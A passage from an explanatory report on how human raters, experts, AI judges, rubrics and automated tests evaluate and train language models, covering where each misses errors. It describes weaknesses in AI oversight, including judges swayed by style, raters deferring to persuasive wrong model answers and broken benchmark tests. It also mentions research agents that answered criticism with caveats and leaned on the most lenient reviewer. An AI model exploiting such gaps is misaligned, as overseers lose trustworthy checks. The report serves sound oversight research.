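| Dawid–Skene for preferences (Huang and colleagues) | Agreement among raters | Crowd workers and domain experts |
| REALM (Ghiasvand and colleagues) | Agreement with the model during training | Crowd workers; simulated |
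| Signed trust values (Hosseini and colleagues) | Agreement with the learned reward | Simulated |
| Competence scores (Shejole and colleagues) | Agreement with the learned ranking | Crowd workers, with simulated spammers added |

Only Huang and colleagues used feedback from domain experts, so there is little evidence that any of these methods can identify a specialist.

### How a specialist can look unreliable

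They might fail, for example, when five people check 100 answers, 30 of which contain an error that only a specialist can see. Four lay raters pass all 100, and the specialist flags the 30.

| | Each lay rater | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy against reference labels | 70% | 100% |

Dawid–Skene starts from the majority verdict, which is that all 100 answers are correct. Judged against that verdict, the lay raters appear almost perfect and the specialist appears to make 30 mistakes. The next round gives the lay raters even more influence, so the verdicts stay the same.

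Only outside evidence can show whether the specialist found 30 real errors or flagged 30% of the answers at random. A better calculation on the same votes would not help, because the specialist's votes fit both explanations equally well. The lay raters give every answer the same verdict, so their votes contain no information about which answers are wrong.

A majority vote can also go wrong when the raters are all experts. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives the example of junior doctors who learned from the same senior colleague and make highly correlated mistakes when they label medical images. If they outnumber doctors trained elsewhere, the vote favours their shared view.

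Reference labels reverse the accuracy ratings in the example. But a developer who measures everyone's accuracy correctly can still get the wrong verdicts. Suppose the lay raters are 70% accurate and the specialist, who has occasional lapses, is 95% accurate. If the developer weights each vote by overall accuracy, the two sides are:

four lay raters: 4 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 3.39

specialist: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94

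The four lay raters outvote the specialist, so the wrong answers pass. With only three lay raters, the specialist would have won by 2.94 to 2.54. The fourth lay rater changes the result despite noticing nothing that the other three missed.

The sum is wrong because it treats the four votes as separate evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that weighted voting of this kind suits judges whose mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If four independent raters were each 70% accurate, all four would be wrong together on only 0.8% of answers. These four are all wrong together on 30%. Counted as a single rater, they would have a weight of 0.85 and be easily outweighed.

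### When experts disagree

Giving experts more weight makes less sense if they disagree with one another. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out when a simple majority vote is already the best possible method. They argue that expert judgements and reference labels carry the same human uncertainty as other judgements, even though they cost much more.

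According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts who judged the same item in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. Yet ranking a set of models by the experts' labels gave the same order as ranking them by the crowd's. A developer who only wants to compare a few models may not need experts, because many disagreements cancel out. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so the choice of raters matters more when training one.

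Raters agree much more on some tasks. In *EditScore* (2025), experts in generative AI ranked edited images, and one pair's rankings matched the full panel's majority more than 97% of the time. Unlike crowd workers, who usually work in isolation, these experts did not, which may have helped them agree.

An expert may not agree with their own earlier judgement. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although the rest changed by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

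Lin and colleagues also trained a model to imitate each expert. On average, it matched the experts' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. Adding the experts' own descriptions of their criteria made the model worse at imitating seven of the nine experts. The experts had written those descriptions after scoring, so some may have been rationalisations. Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in professional judgement.

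Disagreement about taste is clearest when correctness is not in question. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 software engineers compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem, but one might have more comments or use a different algorithm. Three engineers rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

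The engineers' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points, compared with 1.94 if they had picked points on the scale at random. On how many comments a program should have, they differed by 1.93 points, almost the same as random choice. They had all passed a test that required them to tell, without a mistake, which programs had more comments, more separate modules or greater complexity, so they could see these differences but disagreed on which version was better.

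A method that estimates raters' reliability from how often they agree would treat an engineer with unusual tastes as inaccurate, and it could discard valid lay preferences. In the study of literary imitations, trained readers agreed with one another far more often than general readers did. Such a method would therefore probably give trained readers more weight, although most chatbot users are general readers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* argues that preference data should reflect the model's intended audience, which can be extremely broad.

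One way to protect unusual preferences is to check whether each annotator answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators have no real opinion on what they are rating and invent one on the spot. An annotator with a genuine preference should give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, even if few other people share that preference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

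That figure shows how much the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. The inconsistent annotators may also have had different values from the rest. Self-consistency checks cannot detect errors that a rater always misses, because a lay rater who approves the same wrong dose every time is consistent.

### Weighting by error class and separating out taste

Experts disagree about comments in code, but that is no reason to ignore a pharmacist who says that a dose is too high. A developer can ask about these judgements separately and set each rater's weight for each question.

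In the example with 100 answers, the lay raters pass every answer, correct or wrong. The Dawid–Skene formula, calculated from reference labels, therefore gives each of their passes a weight of ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0. If the specialist catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers, a flag from the specialist has a weight of 2.94, which outweighs passes from any number of lay raters. This works even though the lay raters make the same mistakes, because their votes have no weight.

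The result depends on measuring the rates separately for each error class. If the batch also contained 30 answers with broken tables, which everyone flags, the lay raters would catch half of all the errors. Each pass from a lay rater would then count as evidence that an answer is correct, with a weight of 0.69. Four passes would total 2.77, just below the specialist's 2.94, and five would total 3.47. Five lay raters could then outvote the specialist on doses because of their skill at noticing broken tables.

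Before anyone checks an answer, the developer knows the subject of the question but not what kind of error the answer might contain. For a medical question, the developer can ask raters whether the dose is right, whether the answer is clear and whether the table displays properly, and weight their votes differently on each point. Lay raters' votes on clarity would count in full.

Ghiasvand and colleagues learned a separate β for each rater on each of three tests. In simulations where every rater was good at only one test, the largest model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 61.4%. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns a rater's expertise from the data and lets it vary with the context, much as Daniels-Koch and Freedman proposed. It uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose the final model, so it too needs some outside evidence.

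Other researchers separate correctness from taste through the instructions they give raters or the items they choose. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators see a reference answer and judge correctness first. They consider length, fluency and formatting only when two answers are otherwise tied, and they may declare a tie. The reference answer supplies knowledge a rater may lack, so this approach suits lay raters, but only for questions that have such an answer.

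*TripScore* showed its travel experts only plans that had already passed automatic checks, so they could concentrate on which plan was better without spending time on impossible itineraries. Their preferences were still hard to predict. A scoring formula fitted to their majority choices matched them on 60.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking raters separate questions won't make their ratings fully independent, because a rater who dislikes a model's answer may also mark it down for accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers seem to have done.

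### What expert feedback costs

Cecil and Freedman paid their medical adjudicators $130 an hour, and the general readers in the literary study earned about $15 an hour. If each judgement takes three minutes, a specialist's costs $6.50 and a lay rater's costs $0.75. In the example, the four lay raters would cost $300 for the 100 answers and the specialist would cost $650. The $300 buys no information about the specialist errors, and with the wrong weights the lay judgements make the verdicts worse.

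Specialists don't have to read every answer. If 2,000 of 10,000 answers concern medicines, sending only those to a pharmacist would cost $13,000, compared with $65,000 for all 10,000. *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly suggests choosing the most important items for an expert to relabel.

Sending specialists the answers on which lay raters disagree is a sensible way to resolve random mistakes, but it misses mistakes that the lay raters share. In the example, the four lay raters agree about all 100 answers, so the specialist would receive none of them. A developer therefore also needs to send specialists some answers that all the lay raters have passed. If 30% of those answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 would estimate the error rate to within about nine percentage points and cost $650.

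Measuring each rater's detection rate costs more. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten points, a developer needs about 100 known errors of the relevant class. If one answer in ten contains such an error, a specialist would have to read about 1,000 answers to find them, at a cost of $6,500. Each lay rater would then need five hours to judge the 100 errors, plus time to judge correct answers so that the developer can measure false alarms. Shejole and colleagues describe such test questions as inefficient and costly, so they try to do without them.

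Planting errors in correct answers would reduce the specialist's work. A developer could also measure one rate for all lay raters on each subject. That would hide differences between individuals but would be enough to show that a lay rater's approval of a drug dose is very weak evidence that the dose is correct.

These measurements also go out of date, because training changes which errors remain. If lay raters catch a smaller share of the new model's errors than they did of an earlier model's, a developer who relies on the old detection rate will give their approval too much weight. Raters therefore need new tests when the model changes.

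## AI judges and AI-assisted raters

Having specialists read every answer costs too much, and language models can answer many medical and legal questions that lay raters can't. A developer can therefore use a model to replace or assist the rater. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 flagged mistakes in medical answers that expert annotators had not marked, and medical adjudicators confirmed most of them. But a model used as a judge or assistant may miss an error because it lacks the same knowledge as the model that made it.

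### Corrections that an AI judge does not recognise

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined whether models can use corrections from users, and whether an LLM judge notices the improvement. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions about subjects such as software, mathematics and logic. Another model then planted four kinds of fault in the answers: reversing a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, swapping one name for another, or flipping a logical condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would have deleted every account.

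Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. The table shows how often they fixed the fault. The two middle rows come from a sample of 400 answers.

| What the user's comment told the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
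| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Users who know the right answer help most, but a user who can say only that something is wrong still helps.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used 1,000 real comments from public collections of conversations. A model picked out the comments and discarded those that expressed a personal wish, such as a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Access to the comment raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%.

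Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which of the two revisions was better, without seeing the user's comment, and could declare a tie. In some cases, only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, so that revision should always have won.

| Cases where only one revision fixed the fault | Number of cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, revised by Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
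| Planted faults, revised by Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real comments, revised by Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real comments, revised by Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The remaining 66% of verdicts include ties, so the judge did not choose the unrepaired answer in all of those cases. Even so, a developer who relied on this judge to measure the value of users' corrections would greatly underestimate it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is why earlier research found such corrections unhelpful.

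Part of the problem seems to be a preference for style. Revisions made with the comment contained more changes to facts, completeness and logic, while those made without it focused more on tone and formatting. When the judge compared the original answers with copies that differed little apart from a planted fault, it failed to prefer the original only about 1.5% of the time. Even if all those failures were among the 205 cases in the first row, the judge would have recognised more than three-quarters of the faults there, compared with the 54.6% it recognised when the answers also differed in other ways.

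AI judges also do worse when they lack knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions, again using only pairs in which one answer had fixed the fault. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2% when it needed the comment to do so. Qwen3-8B chose the fixed answer in 67.6% of its own pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 81% of them.

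Some faults may be hard for every model to detect, so the 15.5-point gap does not prove that models are especially bad at detecting their own. Either way, a judge that is no more capable than the model it judges will tend to be least reliable on errors that the model can't correct, which are also the errors where outside knowledge is most valuable to a developer.

The real-world figures are less certain than those for planted faults because a model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and human annotators agreed with it less on real cases. The agreement score, where 0 again means chance, was 0.81 on planted faults but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Real users can also be mistaken, or object without giving enough detail for anyone to verify a fix. The 34% and 54% may therefore be quite inaccurate, but the 54.6% for planted faults shows the same weakness with more reliable labels.

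The annotators found it too hard to compare whole pairs of revisions because the answers were long and covered many subjects, so there is also no human figure to compare with the judge's. A lay rater might have done worse than the judge.

### Applying written rules

LLM judges look much better when their instructions contain the knowledge they need. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. One task was to decide whether a text presents climate change as a security issue. Thirteen language models, three doctoral students trained in political science and 165 crowd workers classified the texts using the same written rules.

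The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer rules increased agreement between the students and the more capable models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers should not assume the person is always right when a person and a model disagree.

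The study measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a misreading shared by students and models would count as a success. The students were the study's three authors and not experts on all 14 subjects. They also wrote the rules with help from GPT-5.5, although the main findings held for three studies that had their own, more detailed rules. Crowd workers usually have less training and less reason to pay attention, and the comparison does not show which difference explains their lower agreement.

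This result is compatible with the judge's poor performance on user corrections. In the political science tasks, the model had rules for what to look for, and the evidence was in the text. But an answer that approves a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol doesn't include the single-dose limit, so the judge has to know it already. There is therefore a good case for using models instead of crowd workers to apply written rules, but a weaker one for using them instead of a pharmacist.

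Nakamura and colleagues suggest that researchers have several models classify each text and then send people the texts on which the models disagree. This should find ambiguous texts, but it will not find an error that all the models share.

Developers can instead check a judge against experts before relying on it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which several experts first judge the same answers independently, to see whether they can apply the standards consistently. The AI judge then has to reproduce the experts' final labels with an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are right, called precision, with the share of errors that it catches:

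F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

A single score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the test set contains 50 formatting errors and 50 wrong doses, and the judge catches every formatting error but only five of the wrong doses, with no false alarms. Its precision is 1 and its overall detection rate is 0.55, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The judge passes, although it misses 90% of the wrong doses. To notice this, a developer would need a separate score for each error class.

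### Judging research proposals

Models do worse when experts find it hard to say what makes an answer good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

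Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences matched 68% of the time, counting only judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the 92 pairs with confident judgements and scores that differed by at least two points.

They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. For each proposal, they used the score of one researcher, chosen at random from the two who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals in a pair, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

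The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model was only narrowly better than chance. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Baig and colleagues explain that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's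 stated probability by up to 25 points.

Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. Models given these examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked.

The labels in *TASTE* are researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. One commenter objected that neither had the resources to form a considered view. The benchmark shows that models are poor substitutes for these researchers' judgement, which may itself be a poor guide to good research.

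### Raters who see a model's answers

When a model assists a rater, the rater still makes the final decision and may know something the model doesn't. Whether this improves the result depends on what the rater does when the model is wrong.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding online study participants. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and covered tasks such as checking facts, noticing when an AI was lying and recognising unsafe plans for robots. Every question had a reference answer. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

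Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of questions only the groups were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

In one form of help, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

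| Questions that the groups answered correctly, per 1,000 | Without help | With Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| All questions | 625 | 617 |

With the help, the groups corrected 56 fewer of the model's errors but got 48 more of the other questions right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the help had removed almost half of the raters' value for finding the model's mistakes.

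In the second form of help, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of sharing the tasks as intended.

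Raters rarely rejected Sonnet's first choice when it was wrong, even though they were offered several answers to help them do so. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they may have chosen wrongly because Sonnet gave more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer.

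The effects varied widely by topic. Sonnet's answers and Gemini's smaller tasks each raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. Seeing Sonnet's answers lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 26.3 points, perhaps because the assistant could not search the web and raters working alone may have searched it. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's smaller tasks.

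Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the participants could explain some of the change. Also, "wrong" describes the answer each model gave when tested alone. On two datasets, the model tested alone could search the web and the assistant could not, so raters did not always see the same mistake. Still, the drop was similar in size for both models.

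An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a milder version of this pattern. People answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The help did not clearly make people worse at correcting the model's errors, but almost all of its benefit came on questions the model had already answered correctly.

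Shi and colleagues also tried combining the answers afterwards, choosing the model's or the group's according to how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below always using the model or the group, whichever was more accurate overall. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. When comparing a question the group got right with one it got wrong, the raters agreed more on the first only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

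The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Asking a second model therefore adds less new information than asking unassisted lay raters, even though the raters were slightly less accurate. Raters lose some of that independence once they have seen a model's answers. If their votes become preference data, the votes will pass more of the model's errors back into training. Assisted raters also make more of the same mistakes, so methods that reward agreement could treat them as more reliable.

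### Help that leaves the verdict to the rater

Showing raters evidence seems to work better than showing them a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to help fact-check AI-written text, and their accuracy improved. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. The study also found that choosing between human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. The larger study, also led by Jain, did not replicate this result across its wider range of tasks.

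Evidence can supply a fact that a lay rater lacks. A rater shown the dosing table from a paracetamol label can check the answer against the single-dose limit, but one shown only the verdict "safe" has to decide whether to believe it. Evidence will help less when the rater needs training to interpret it, as with the graduate-level science questions in *GPQA*.

A critic model helps in another way, by pointing out possible faults in an answer. Shi and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), which looks for bugs in code, improved the performance of the people who used it, but that people and critic together did no better than the critic alone. A developer who only wants to find more bugs might therefore run the critic without people, unless they are needed to weed out false alarms. They also report that debate, in which models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, helps mainly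 when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, which is often the case when the judge is a lay rater.

Flags from a model can also help specialists. In Cecil and Freedman's review, the medical adjudicators could check the claims GPT-5 had flagged instead of searching whole answers, and they still overruled the model about a fifth of the time. This method finds only errors that the model flags, so a developer would still need specialists to read some unflagged passages.

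Shi and colleagues suggest having raters record their own judgement before they see any advice. This would at least preserve what they noticed, because the developer could keep both the first and final answers. The physicians described earlier answered first but still gave up about a third of their correct answers after seeing a model's wrong answer.

That result shows that expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice, but none of these studies compares how often experts and lay raters resist the same wrong advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has a design that researchers could adapt. Psychology students first answered questions and stated their confidence. In one experiment, the assistant then disagreed with each student about the correct answer they were most confident in, where confidence averaged 95%. Some students talked with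 the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named the wrong answer. The same design, with pharmacists and lay raters answering questions about drug doses, could show how much professional knowledge protects a rater and whether a persuasive conversation misleads raters more than a one-line hint.

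## Tests, proofs and expert rubrics

A pharmacist can catch wrong paracetamol doses by reading each answer, or can write down the single-dose limit once and have a program check every answer against it. The program will then flag a 2,000 mg dose even if no clinician reads the answer. The pharmacist still determines what counts as an error, but by writing the check instead of rating the answers. If the pharmacist writes down only the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, the program will always accept 2,000 mg twice a day, even though each dose exceeds the single-dose limit.

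### Who decides what counts as an error

| Check | What goes in | What the check scores | Who decides what counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program | Whether it returns the expected results for chosen inputs | The author of the tests |
| Answer key | A final answer | Whether it matches the stored answer | The author of the key |
| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Whether every step follows from the rules | The authors of the definitions and of the statement to prove |
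| Expert rubric | Free text | Which written criteria it meets | The experts who write and weight the criteria, and the judge who applies them |

Suppose a model writes a program that calculates children's paracetamol doses at 15 mg per kilogram but omits the 1,000 mg limit. The program passes tests for children of 10, 20 and 30 kg, whose correct doses are 150, 300 and 450 mg. It would fail a test for an 80 kg teenager, because it returns 1,200 mg. Any programmer can run that test, but only somebody who knows about the limit would think to write it.

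Grading against an answer key requires no judgement once the key exists, but it checks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks.

A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter. It checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if it finds a single gap. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check the construction of a simple quantum field theory, one without interactions between particles. They proved that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a list of conditions that such a theory should meet. Lean can't establish whether those are the right conditions.

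### Training on verifiable rewards

Developers also use checks like these to train models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a verifier replaces the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. The reward is usually 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. In one version, before any rescaling, each answer's advantage is:

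advantage = its reward − average reward of the other answers

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and each failing answer has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

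Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes the use of this method for a model with 314 billion parameters. The company trained six specialist versions of the model with GRPO, using verifiers from 13 domains. It trained a seventh, for software engineering, on examples of successful work, and then combined the abilities of all seven in one model. The table shows some of the checks.

| Training task | Check | Reward |
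|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal | A program specific to the task examines the outcome | 1 or 0 |
| Mathematics | Software compares the answers; an LLM judge assesses proofs and other answers that the software can't compare | Depends on correctness |
| Programming and scientific computing | Test cases; an LLM judge where automatic checks are unreliable | Depends on correctness |
| Difficult open-ended questions | An LLM judge grades the answer correct, partial, not attempted or incorrect | 1, 0.666, 0.333 or 0 |
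| Spreadsheets, slides and reports | An LLM judge compares the document with a reference, in both orders | 1, 0.5 or 0 |
| Conversation in Korean | An LLM judge applies a strict language rubric | A base reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion |

Much of this training still depends on an LLM judge, which can itself miss errors. Motif Technologies explains that fixed rules can't reliably assess a document's quality, so its judge compares each document with a reference, using criteria written for the task. Whoever produced the reference and criteria strongly influences what the model learns.

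The reward values also reflect judgements about what matters. Leaving partial answers aside, a model with a 40% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.4 for answering and 0.333 for declining. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above about one in three. That threshold may be reasonable for general questions, but a pharmacist would be very unlikely to accept it for drug doses.

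For software engineering, the company kept only solutions that passed the tests and then removed any that copied the known fix from the internet or from the project's history. The second filter was needed because a copied fix passes the same tests as an original one.

### Rubrics written by physicians

A program can't compare a page of medical advice with an answer key. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as a fact it should include or advice it should avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

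rubric score = points earned ÷ most points an answer could earn

A hypothetical rubric for the paracetamol question gives 8 points for stating the single-dose limit, 5 for asking about other medicines that contain paracetamol, 2 for clear wording and −9 for approving too large a dose. A clear answer that asks about other medicines but approves 2,000 mg at once scores 5 + 2 − 9 = −2 out of a possible 15. If whoever wrote the rubric had forgotten the single-dose limit, the rubric would lack the first and last criteria, and the same answer would score 7 out of 7.

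Specific criteria can expose errors that go unnoticed under a general instruction to look for mistakes. This probably explains why Google's medical search summaries did well on a general accuracy check, while more than a fifth of those tested against physicians' lists made a claim the physicians had warned against. But a list covers only the errors its authors foresaw, so an answer can add a new false claim and still get full marks.

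Physicians also disagree about how serious an error is, as Farrow and colleagues' clinical reviewers did in about three cases in ten. If one physician would deduct nine points for an error and another would deduct two, the score depends on which of them wrote the rubric. If several physicians reviewed each rubric, it would depend less on one person's opinion, and they would not have to repeat the review for each answer.

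### Faulty keys and tests

A rater's mistake usually affects one judgement, but a mistake in a check affects every model that a developer tests or trains with it. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an audit by Yue and Vance, who also ran the experiments on what models learn from AI graders. They had 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answer 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the key. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

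The 63 errors are only 1.2% of the questions, too few to matter much when comparing weak models, but they matter more for strong ones. If a model scored 95% and had answered all 63 correctly, almost a quarter of the answers marked wrong would be errors in the answer key. The true number of wrong keys may also be higher, because a key is unlikely to look suspicious when the models make the same mistake as its author.

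Tests for software can be wrong in more ways. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in open-source programs, and tests check their fixes. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software developers screen an older one for unclear instructions and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) still refers to fundamental problems with the benchmark's design and with contamination, which occurs when models have seen test material during training.

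OpenAI then audited another popular benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, using AI agents under human supervision and a separate round of human annotation. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A test might reject a working program because it requires a function name that isn't in the instructions. It might also accept a fix that doesn't work because it never runs the faulty part of the program. If all the broken tasks rejected working programs, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. If they all accepted faulty fixes, a poor programmer could gain points on about 30% of the tasks.

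Outsiders can't always tell which benchmarks have such faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

In training, the effect of a wrong answer key depends on how often the model gives the same wrong answer. If all eight of the model's answers to a question are correct, all eight earn zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. If one answer instead matches the wrong key, it has an advantage of +1, and training makes that error more likely.

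Motif Technologies removed questions that the starting model never solved in several attempts. This would discard some questions with wrong answer keys, along with those that were too hard. But it would keep questions where the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, and training on those teaches it the error.

### Research that runs but does not answer the question

Even a check that makes no mistakes can cover too little of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing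 power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question.

The agents did almost everything that a program could have checked. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden data. Yet the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

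The main faults were in the reasoning. One agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found that none of them worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment was correct. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A reader has to know which other methods were worth trying to recognise that as a mistake.

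AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But it mixed the serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

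The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Ordinary peer review isn't very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Even so, scores of 1 and 2 are far below acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but they show that working code and reproducible results don't guarantee a sound paper. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which a simple program could have caught.

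### Epoch's own work, graded by hand

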